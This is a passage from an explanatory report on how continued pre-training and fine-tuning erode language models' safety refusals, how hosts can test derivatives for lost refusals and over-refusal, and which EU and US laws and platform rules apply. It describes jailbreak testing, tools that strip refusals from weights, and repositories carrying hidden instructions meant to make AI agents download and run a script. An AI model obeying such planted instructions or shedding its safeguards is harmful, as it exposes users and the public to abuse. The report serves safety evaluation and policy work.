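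| Dark Experience Replay (*Unforgotten Safety*) | Stored requests and the original model's outputs | 2.8 points fewer maths problems solved | Up to 14.4% on the maths task, from 1.3% with plain fine-tuning |
| SafeAnchor (Guo, Wu and Yiu) | 500 safety examples and about 18% more computing per training step | 1.3 points lower in the new fields after three rounds | Not part of the safety score |
| Renewed safety tuning (Lim and colleagues) | 25,000 examples | About 3% lower on general benchmarks | Up to 1.0%, from 0.2% |
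| Reusable adapter (Wang and colleagues) | 3,000 safety examples per family and a few per derivative | Almost none | Still to be checked |

The over-refusal figure for Dark Experience Replay comes from the test with harmful examples in the training data. In the same test, Learning without Forgetting refused only 3.0% of harmless requests and needed no safety examples. But its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the harmful share of the data increased from 10% to 20%, so it suits developers who are confident that their data is clean.

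For the national laboratory, renewed safety tuning is probably the easiest place to start, because fine-tuning usually follows continued pre-training anyway. The examples should include refusals and harmless requests, in English and the national language. A safety set the size of Lim and colleagues' would have added less than 0.2% to Ng and colleagues' fine-tuning data.

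## How can a host tell whether a retrained model has lost its refusals?

To check whether a retrained model has lost its refusals, a host can give the same prompts to the model and its parent and compare the answers. This costs much less than training, but it requires several hundred harmful requests, people who speak the new language and a check that the answers make sense. In a smaller or cruder test, chance and scoring errors can easily exceed the five to eight points that the OLMo 2 models lost.

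### What to compare

The parent in this test is the instruct model that the developer retrained. If the developer started from a base model, the host can still compare the derivative with the family's instruct model, but a difference between them wouldn't be erosion.

The host should prompt each model in that model's own chat template, with the system prompt and temperature the host will use in deployment. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token.) The host should test harmful requests in the parent's main language and in the new one, both plainly worded and inside jailbreaks.

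The test should also include harmless requests, to catch over-refusal. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, built a suitable set of harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages and English. For each language, an AI model wrote about 500 scenarios set in a country where people speak that language, then two harmful and two harmless requests per scenario. The requests for each scenario share a setting and differ only in intent. Native speakers checked the labels and translations.

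*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research questions, scores a model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refuses from the share of risky ones it refuses. In the earlier example, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 4%, the score falls from 85 to 76. The host should still look at both shares, because very different models can have the same score. For example, a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing both score zero.

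### Answers that make no sense

A model that writes badly can look safe because its answers are too poor to help anyone. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and don't count it as safe behaviour. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for safety in English but 32 in the African languages, where it scored 8 for language quality. A tester who counted only harmful answers would have missed much of this gap.

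The same thing can happen in English. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models at four temperatures and found that they complied least with harmful requests at the highest temperature. He suggests their answers may have been less coherent.

The test can also count useless answers as harmful. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), language models used as judges tend to overrate the harmfulness of replies that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop. The test therefore needs separate labels for refusals, usable harmful answers and useless answers.

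### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for a list of phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses a model that changes the subject or refuses in a language the list doesn't cover. It also counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports 37.4% agreement between keyword matching and human judges, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Language models fine-tuned on human labels scored over 80%. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the less direct refusals.

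Keyword matching can detect refusals in a narrow setting. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that a list of ten phrases agreed with the WildGuard classifier on 97% to 99% of answers. But their models had all learned to refuse from the same data, so they probably used similar words. Refusals would be harder to detect this way in a model retrained in Hausa.

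Language models are usually better judges, but some often fail to return a judgment. When Azime and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to judge answers to harmful prompts in African languages, 71% of its judgments failed or were blocked by safeguards. The figure was 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they chose as their judge. People who checked samples in three languages agreed with at least 87% of its labels.

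Jailbroken answers are harder to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automated judges did little better than chance at matching 6,642 human labels. That result overstates the problem for an ordinary test, because the researchers included only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out obvious refusals. Still, people should label a sample of the answers and use those labels to correct the automated count. If the judge flags 20% of answers as harmful and people agree with 60% of those flags, the corrected rate is 12%, plus any harmful answers the judge missed. The sample should include answers from both models, since the judge may make different mistakes on each.

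### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose that the parent fulfils 5% of harmful requests and the derivative fulfils 10%. With n prompts per model, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because both models receive the same prompts, the tester can often do better by looking at the prompts on which they differ. If only the derivative fulfils b of them and only the parent fulfils c, the interval is

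(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The last column of the table shows the best case for pairing, in which the derivative fulfils every request the parent did, plus others. Pairing doesn't help if the two models' failures are unrelated.

| Harmful prompts | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired (best case) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 ± 7.3 points | 5 ± 4.3 points |
| 400 | 5 ± 3.6 points | 5 ± 2.1 points |
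| 1,000 | 5 ± 2.3 points | 5 ± 1.4 points |

With 100 prompts and no pairing, the derivative could be anywhere from 2 points safer than its parent to 12 points less safe. With 400 prompts, a real loss is likely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gives an example of a paired test in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 prompts only without tools and 96 only with them, a gap too large to put down to chance.

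Without pairing, even a test with 400 prompts would detect a true rise from 5% to 10% only about three times in four. A test may therefore find no significant loss because it is too small. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents after an update, addresses this by allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A model passes only if the test finds no significant decline and was large enough that it would probably have detected one.

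*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a small test can mislead. In a test with ten prompts, further training seemed to cut a model's refusals by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Even then, results varied across three replicates, with drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points.

The prompts must also differ from one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for groups of similar prompts:

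effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Chae and colleagues' 750 outputs per national model came from only ten requests. Even with a correlation of 0.1, those outputs would be equivalent to about 89 independent prompts.

### The Canadian experiments

Seemingly trivial changes by the tester or developer can also shift safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With some extra Llama runs, this gave 150 checkpoints, which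 they each tested on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Scores also varied when the researchers tested exactly the same model five times, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to write abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned model produced a rebuke in one run and the abuse in another.

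The extra runs trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, so new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The study is better evidence about testing than about whether further training erodes safety tuning. It describes the two starting models as instruction-tuned but gives the names of the base versions. If Fraser and colleagues used the base versions, the models had little safety tuning to lose.

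A host can't remove all of this variation, but it can measure it by testing the unchanged parent twice. When Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on 200 maths problems, nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, even at a temperature of zero. A difference between parent and derivative should be clearly larger than the difference between the parent's two runs.

Collecting several answers per prompt also helps. Larsen found that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, got different verdicts across 20 combinations of seed and temperature. He recommends one answer per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. A host still needs to test many prompts, because repeating one prompt only tests that request.

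### Identically trained models, different weaknesses

A fixed list of jailbreaks may miss the ones that work best on a particular model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of one billion parameters, three pre-trained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They gave two copies of each base model the same instruction and safety tuning, changing only the order of the examples. They then tested each of the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sending each prompt 20 times.

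Two models tuned from the same base model had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 between how often each prompt got past one model's refusals and how often it got past the other's. For models from separate pre-training runs on the same text, the correlation was 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the training text.

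WildGuard, which also scored the OLMo 2 safety tests, missed many refusals here. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to 28% after checking its labels by hand. Human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern as the automated labels, so WildGuard's errors probably don't explain the main finding. It is not known whether the finding holds for much larger models.

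A fixed list of jailbreak prompts is still useful for estimating how often jailbreaks work overall. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same text. But the list is a poor guide to a model's worst weakness.

A derivative shares its parent's pre-training run, so jailbreaks that worked on the parent are a sensible place to start testing. But the closest pairs in this study differed only in the order of their tuning examples. Continued pre-training on billions of tokens is a much bigger change and could create new weaknesses.

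Choosing jailbreaks by their results on the parent would also bias the comparison. If the host uses only jailbreaks that failed on the parent, the derivative can only look equally safe or less safe. The host should choose a wide mix of jailbreaks before testing either model, then search for new ones on the derivative and report those results separately.

### Why a certificate can't cover a recipe

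A certificate should apply to one particular set of weights, because two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe can differ a lot in safety, as the Canadian results show. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation in pre-training. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run with the same text, order and starting weights, tiny differences in the hardware's calculations produced a model with noticeably different weaknesses.

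Passing a refusal test after one stage of training also doesn't guarantee passing after the next. Lu and colleagues trained copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model on 500 million tokens of different kinds of text, then gave every copy the same instruction tuning. After that, a copy trained on web pages and one trained on safety-related text refused harmful requests about equally often. The same preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points for the web-page copy and 24 points for the safety-text copy.

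A developer who updates a certified model therefore has to test it again. A host can confirm that it has the certified version by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. If any weight changes, the hash changes too. A compressed copy has different weights, so it needs its own test.

### Refusal is not capability

A refusal test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. In Fraser and colleagues' study, SORRY-Bench's judge counted a Llama model as fulfilling a request for insults when the model had only made a vague remark about the economy. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Losing refusals matters much less in a model that writes broken code than in one that can fix a failed laboratory procedure.

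A host that tests only for refusals could make the opposite, more dangerous mistake of clearing a model that has become more harmful. Continued pre-training on virology papers could leave a model's refusal rate unchanged while making its answers far more useful to someone building a weapon. The host would need to test both parent and derivative separately for dangerous knowledge, using questions such as the biology ones O'Brien and colleagues used. For a repository host, this knowledge test may matter more than the refusal test, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

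Refusal tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 would complete a 520-prompt test without a failure about 95% of the time.

### What it costs and who could do it

A reasonable test might use 400 plain harmful requests, 400 disguised ones and 400 harmless ones in each of two languages. With three answers per prompt, that makes 14,400 answers for the two models. A rough estimate for an eight-billion-parameter model is:

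- **Generating the answers:** about seven million tokens, or a few hours on one rented graphics processor, for perhaps $20.
- **Automated judging:** about 14 million tokens, or $14 to $70 at $1 to $5 per million.
- **Human checks:** 40 hours for two people per language to label 300 answers each, or $1,000 to $2,000 at $25 to $50 an hour.

Translating and checking a new set of prompts could add $1,500 to $3,000. The total is small for a national laboratory, and most of it pays for labor. Running larger models would cost more, as would searching for new jailbreaks or testing for dangerous knowledge.

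The developer is best placed to run the test because it has the parent model and usually employs people who speak the language. An inference host can also run it, and should test the exact version it offers to the public. A repository host would struggle to test every model it hosts. Han and Takahashi found 2,688 derivatives of just four small models, and testing them all with human checks would cost at least $2.7 million. Automated tests alone might cost about $100 per model, or some $270,000 in total, but would be less reliable in languages the judge handles badly.

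Kaur argues for independent evaluators and for prompts that outside bodies keep private, because developers can train models to pass a public test. A national AI safety institute could do both. It would need permission from any company whose model it used as a judge, or have to run its own judge model. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for "Political Campaigning" partway through their tests, almost certainly because of the benchmark's prompts.

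## Who is legally responsible for a retrained model's safety?

Usually nobody has a specific legal duty to ensure that a retrained model still refuses harmful requests. In the European Union, a developer who retrains someone else's model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. The experiments and national programmes described so far used a few per cent of that original amount at most. The main American state laws on AI safety are aimed at companies that train much larger models.

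### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and first supplies it in the EU under their own name. Laboratories outside the EU and public bodies can both be providers. A free release counts as supplying the model if it is part of a commercial activity, though a national laboratory might dispute that its release is commercial.

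The Act recognises that people modify models into new ones, but doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

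The Commission uses the amount of computing used for a modification as an indicator of significant change. If that amount is more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, the modifier probably counts as a provider.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It is unclear how strictly it will apply the one-third figure. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. Someone who removed a very advanced model's refusals with a few minutes of training might therefore become a provider on the first reading, by changing the model's systemic risk, but not on the second.

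### Working out the threshold

The guidelines include a standard estimate of the computing needed to train a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Retraining usually leaves P unchanged, so it cancels when the new training is divided by the original:

C_new / C_original ≈ D_new / D_original

Li and Lee trained Llama 2 on one billion new tokens, which is 0.05% of the two trillion Meta originally trained it on. They would have needed about 667 billion to reach the threshold of about 33%. The table gives the same calculation for other models, using their developers' approximate token counts.

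| Retraining run | New tokens | Original tokens | Ratio | New tokens needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 billion | 4 trillion | 0.005% | 1.3 trillion |
| Li and Lee, Llama 2 7B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.05% | 0.67 trillion |
| Ng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.3% | 5 trillion |
| AI Sweden, Llama 3 8B | 227 billion | 15 trillion | 1.5% | 5 trillion |
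| Ng and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion | 8 trillion | 2.5% | 2.7 trillion |

Fine-tuning is even further from the threshold. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 Alpaca examples, which at 500 tokens each come to 800,000 tokens, or about 0.000005% of Llama 3.1's original training. Training on them still badly weakened the model's refusals. Using LoRA saves only about a third of the computing, because every token still passes through the whole model.

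If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original developer used, the European Commission instead applies a fixed limit of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. This fixed limit can be much stricter. For an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, it allows training on about 79 billion new tokens. If the developer had disclosed that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be five trillion. A national laboratory could therefore become a provider because the original developer did not disclose its token count.

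The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as its indicative minimum for a general-purpose model. Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the model in Li and Lee's experiment may fall outside these rules altogether.

### What the provider of a modified model owes

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The copyright policy and the public summary of training data have to cover only the new data. The table lists the main duties and the exemptions for models under a free and open-source licence.

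| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
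| Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A national laboratory could train an ordinary model on trillions of new tokens, become its provider and release it under an open-source licence. It would then need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which would show whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a poison. Without the open-source exemption, the laboratory would also have to document how it tested the model and what it found, but the model wouldn't have to pass a refusal test.

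The exemption applies only if the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model are public, and the developer doesn't charge for access. The licence must also let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a licence that sets limits based on the number of users doesn't qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has such a limit, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission.

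Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt anyone from the duties for models with systemic risk. Anyone who modifies such a model using more than a third of its original training compute must notify the European Commission and take on the safety duties in the last row of the table. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

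That reasoning suggests that original providers should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The original developer therefore has some responsibility for what others can easily do to the weights of the most advanced open-weight models, but neither the original developer nor the modifier has an equivalent duty for an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model.

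### Is one third too high?

The best argument for a high threshold is that so many people modify models. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. If the maker of every derivative that Han and Takahashi counted had a provider's duties, regulators would receive thousands of files about hobby projects and customer-service bots, and many small developers would probably give up.

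A computing threshold is also predictable, because a laboratory can work out the ratio before it starts training. It can't know in advance how many refusals the model will lose. Cao and colleagues' results varied widely with the random seed, so a legal duty that depended on lost refusals could apply to one training run and not to another on the same data.

Setting the threshold relative to the computing used in the original training also accounts for model size. Training on the same amount of new text takes more computing on a larger model, so a single fixed limit would catch people who adapt large models much sooner than people who adapt small ones.

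The argument against the one-third threshold is that the amount of computing used in retraining is a very poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues' OLMo 2 models became less safe after further training with around 0.005% of the original computing, and fine-tuning did more damage with much less. Some methods of removing refusals edit the weights directly and need almost no training. The threshold also rises as developers train on more text. A third of Llama 2's training text was 667 billion tokens, while a third of Alibaba's Qwen3's was 12 trillion. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

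*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) calls for guidance that might consider factors such as how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, or whether it puts the model to a high-risk use. It argues that legal duties should depend on control and foreseeability, among other things. By that standard, if retraining weakens a model's refusals, most of the responsibility belongs to the modifier, who chooses the data and can test the result. The original developer can foresee that some retraining will weaken refusals, but not the effect of a particular laboratory's training.

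The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who should document training data, but a bad test of whether a model has become less safe. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much by itself, because the newly covered modifiers of ordinary models would have to document their data but wouldn't have to maintain any particular level of refusals. A country that wanted modifiers to check refusals would need to impose a separate duty to test them.

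### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the main articles on general-purpose models unchanged, including the duties in the table. It also added a duty that resembles a requirement to keep refusals, but only for certain sexual material.

The new rules ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards listed in the regulation include refusal training.

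This ban has no computing threshold. A laboratory that retrained an image generator on harmless pictures and offered it to the public could break the law by letting its safeguards against the banned material lapse, however little training it had done. For the original developer, the ban covers a system made for other purposes only if it can produce the material without "significant technical modification", and the regulation doesn't settle whether a short fine-tuning run is significant. A chatbot that only writes text falls outside the ban on intimate images.

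Another amendment concerns high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. If someone turns an AI system into a high-risk one, they become its provider, and the original provider must help them comply. This includes telling them about known limitations and failures, which could cover a tendency to stop refusing harmful requests after retraining. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The EU has also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems.

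Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. As Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, the European Commission can now demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also ask for a model's weights. In urgent cases where there is initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

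The Commission seems likely to use these powers cautiously. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these discussions fall short. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, have until August 2027 to comply. The threshold could also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note listing a review of computing thresholds among the year's priorities.

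The guidelines don't apply to liability law, so they don't settle who pays if a retrained model injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the product's performance and risk, not on the amount of computing used, so lost refusals could matter even after a small training run. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

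### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing themselves, so adding a little training to a very large model does not make someone a frontier developer. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion new tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and the threshold is roughly 240,000 times higher.

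SB 53 is less clear about whether the original developer must consider later modification. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify. So a company that releases a frontier model's weights should arguably consider whether others could remove the model's refusals, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a test of this.

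New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both place their main duties on large frontier developers, so a laboratory that adapts an eight-billion-parameter model is almost certainly outside them. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, but it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

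An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made the original developer of a very large model responsible for fine-tuned versions unless the new developer had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have made someone responsible for small modifications, but the original developer would have had no control over them once the weights were public.

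### What licences require

Developers can also impose conditions through the licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, notes that open-weight licences increasingly have custom terms. They may ban certain uses, limit the number of users or require particular branding, and some restrict training competing models. A company that runs the model itself also becomes responsible for safeguards against harmful content.

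A licence can prohibit harmful uses without requiring people who modify the model to preserve its refusals. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits many harmful uses, but it allows people to modify the model and doesn't require them to test what the modified model refuses. Qwen3 and OLMo 2 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict harmful uses.

A developer whose licence requires people to preserve a model's refusals might lose the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety limits on how people use a model, but expects the licence to let anyone alter it freely. A requirement to preserve safety tuning looks more like a limit on altering the model.

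Enforcing a model's license against someone who retrains it would be difficult. The developer has to find that person, who may be anonymous or in another country, and then be willing to sue. Copyright may not protect model weights, so the developer could have to rely on contract law against people who never agreed to a contract. Even if the developer wins, other people may already have copies of the retrained model.

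## What must a host do, and which country's law applies?

In the European Union, the United States and Britain, hosts generally have no legal duty to check whether a retrained model still refuses harmful requests. China comes closest to imposing one. Regulators there expect a company that offers a chatbot to the public to show that the chatbot refuses at least 95% of a sample of test questions. Elsewhere, hosts mostly follow their own rules, and the law matters mainly after someone reports illegal material to them.

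### Hugging Face's own rules

Hugging Face's content policy bans models made for certain purposes, but it doesn't set a minimum for what a model must refuse. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an archive of companies' terms, the ban covers content designed to damage computer systems, access them without permission, or generate malicious code.

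One clause comes closer to a duty to preserve safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". The duty falls on the uploader and covers only those two kinds of material. If somebody breaks the rules, Hugging Face can remove the content or close the account. Its explanation of how it moderates models also describes milder steps, such as making a model less visible or letting people download it only on request. Anyone can report a repository, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion.

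These rules leave a lot to judgment. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. According to the article, Hugging Face took down a model in early October that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but left up other models that the same uploader offered as unrestricted and models that other people advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

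The policy bans content "designed to" break into systems, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that purpose. The same model could help a criminal or a company testing its own defences. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks it makes a difference when a large platform offers the finished model to everyone, despite the common argument that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

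The tagged models are only about 0.2% of the roughly three million on Hugging Face, and the count depends on uploaders describing their models honestly. A national laboratory whose model lost some refusals by accident would have no reason to use such a tag, and the platform's policy would probably never affect it.

GitHub, which hosts software code, instead allows code that could serve either attackers or defenders, and restricts it when somebody uses GitHub itself to deliver an attack. Even then it prefers temporary limits, such as requiring people to log in. This rule works for code, but people hardly ever use a model to deliver an attack directly from the repository that hosts it, so the rule would leave nearly all of the tagged models unrestricted.

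Hosts can deal with malicious files more easily than with models that have lost their refusals. A scanner can find a trojan without running the model, but lost refusals show up only when somebody asks the model questions. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five repositories that a security company had reported. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. KIberblick then found one of the files on another host by comparing its cryptographic hash.

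### Content or tool?

Most content moderation deals with posts, pictures and videos, which are the same for everyone who sees them, so a moderator can look at one and decide. A model is partly like this, because it can reproduce things from its training data, but it is also a tool whose output depends on what the user asks. To moderate it the same way, someone would have to judge billions of possible answers, most of them harmless.

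In 2022, a YouTuber trained an open model on several years of posts from a hateful politics forum, then let it post there. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. In the model's favor, it did well on a test of truthfulness, and some researchers wanted it for studying hate speech. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. This decision was harder than removing a hateful post because the model had other uses to weigh.

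In 2019, GitHub removed copies of an app that produced fake nude pictures of women. That was an easier case than a general image model, because the app did nothing else. A general image model can do the same and thousands of other things, and a host can't tell from the weights which use people have in mind.

A model removed by one host may also reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Its users organised to save the models, and 404 Media soon found them on Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). When Transformer reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual images of celebrities, the company removed only some of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

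### When a repository also runs the model

Hugging Face is a repository host, but its "Spaces" also let people use a model in a web browser, often on Hugging Face's own machines. For these, it has some of an inference host's ability to see what users are doing.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit material, and none checked the user's request. When the researchers asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a computer-generated woman, seven did.

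They then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and always returned an error. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests asked the tool to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. These results are about pictures, not about language models refusing dangerous requests, but they show that misuse of a freely available tool can be common even when nobody advertises it for that purpose.

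In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the findings. In her letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cites the company as saying it isn't technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the platform. She asked what the company had tried, and which safeguards it expects from the person who runs a Space and which from the model's developer.

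Hugging Face may be right that it can't install one filter in every Space, since each Space runs its creator's own code. But it doesn't have to read every request to find the worst Spaces. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported that the group had built a prototype that automatically tries out Spaces and flags those that can produce nonconsensual intimate images. Hugging Face could test popular Spaces the same way. A similar test for a chatbot would need many more prompts, because harmful text takes many more forms than a fake nude.

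### What inference hosts ask of customers

Companies that run models for others usually begin with an acceptable use policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers ban certain types of content, such as malware, as well as whole areas of use. The policy is part of the contract, so the host can close the account of a customer who breaks it.

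Hosts also look for breaches. The French company Mistral AI reserves the right to monitor use of its products automatically, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas. Amazon's Bedrock, which runs models from many developers, uses automated checks for violations of Amazon's policy and the developers' own policies. Microsoft's Azure filters requests and answers by default, and customers need approval to weaken the filters. Smaller hosts can use ready-made tools, such as the free service described in OpenAI's *Moderation*, which flags potentially harmful text and images. The host can then block an answer, send it to a person for review or act against the account.

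These checks don't depend on the model's refusals, so they can catch some of what a retrained model fails to refuse. They are much weaker when a customer rents a bare machine and loads the weights onto it. The company that owns the machine has a contract with the customer but normally doesn't see the requests. Legally and practically, it is more like a repository host than a company that runs the model.

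### Three ties to a country

Suppose a laboratory in country A retrains a foreign company's model. It stores the retrained model on rented servers in country B and offers it as a chatbot to people in country C. Each country has a different connection to the service.

| Country | Its tie | What it can do | What it can't easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
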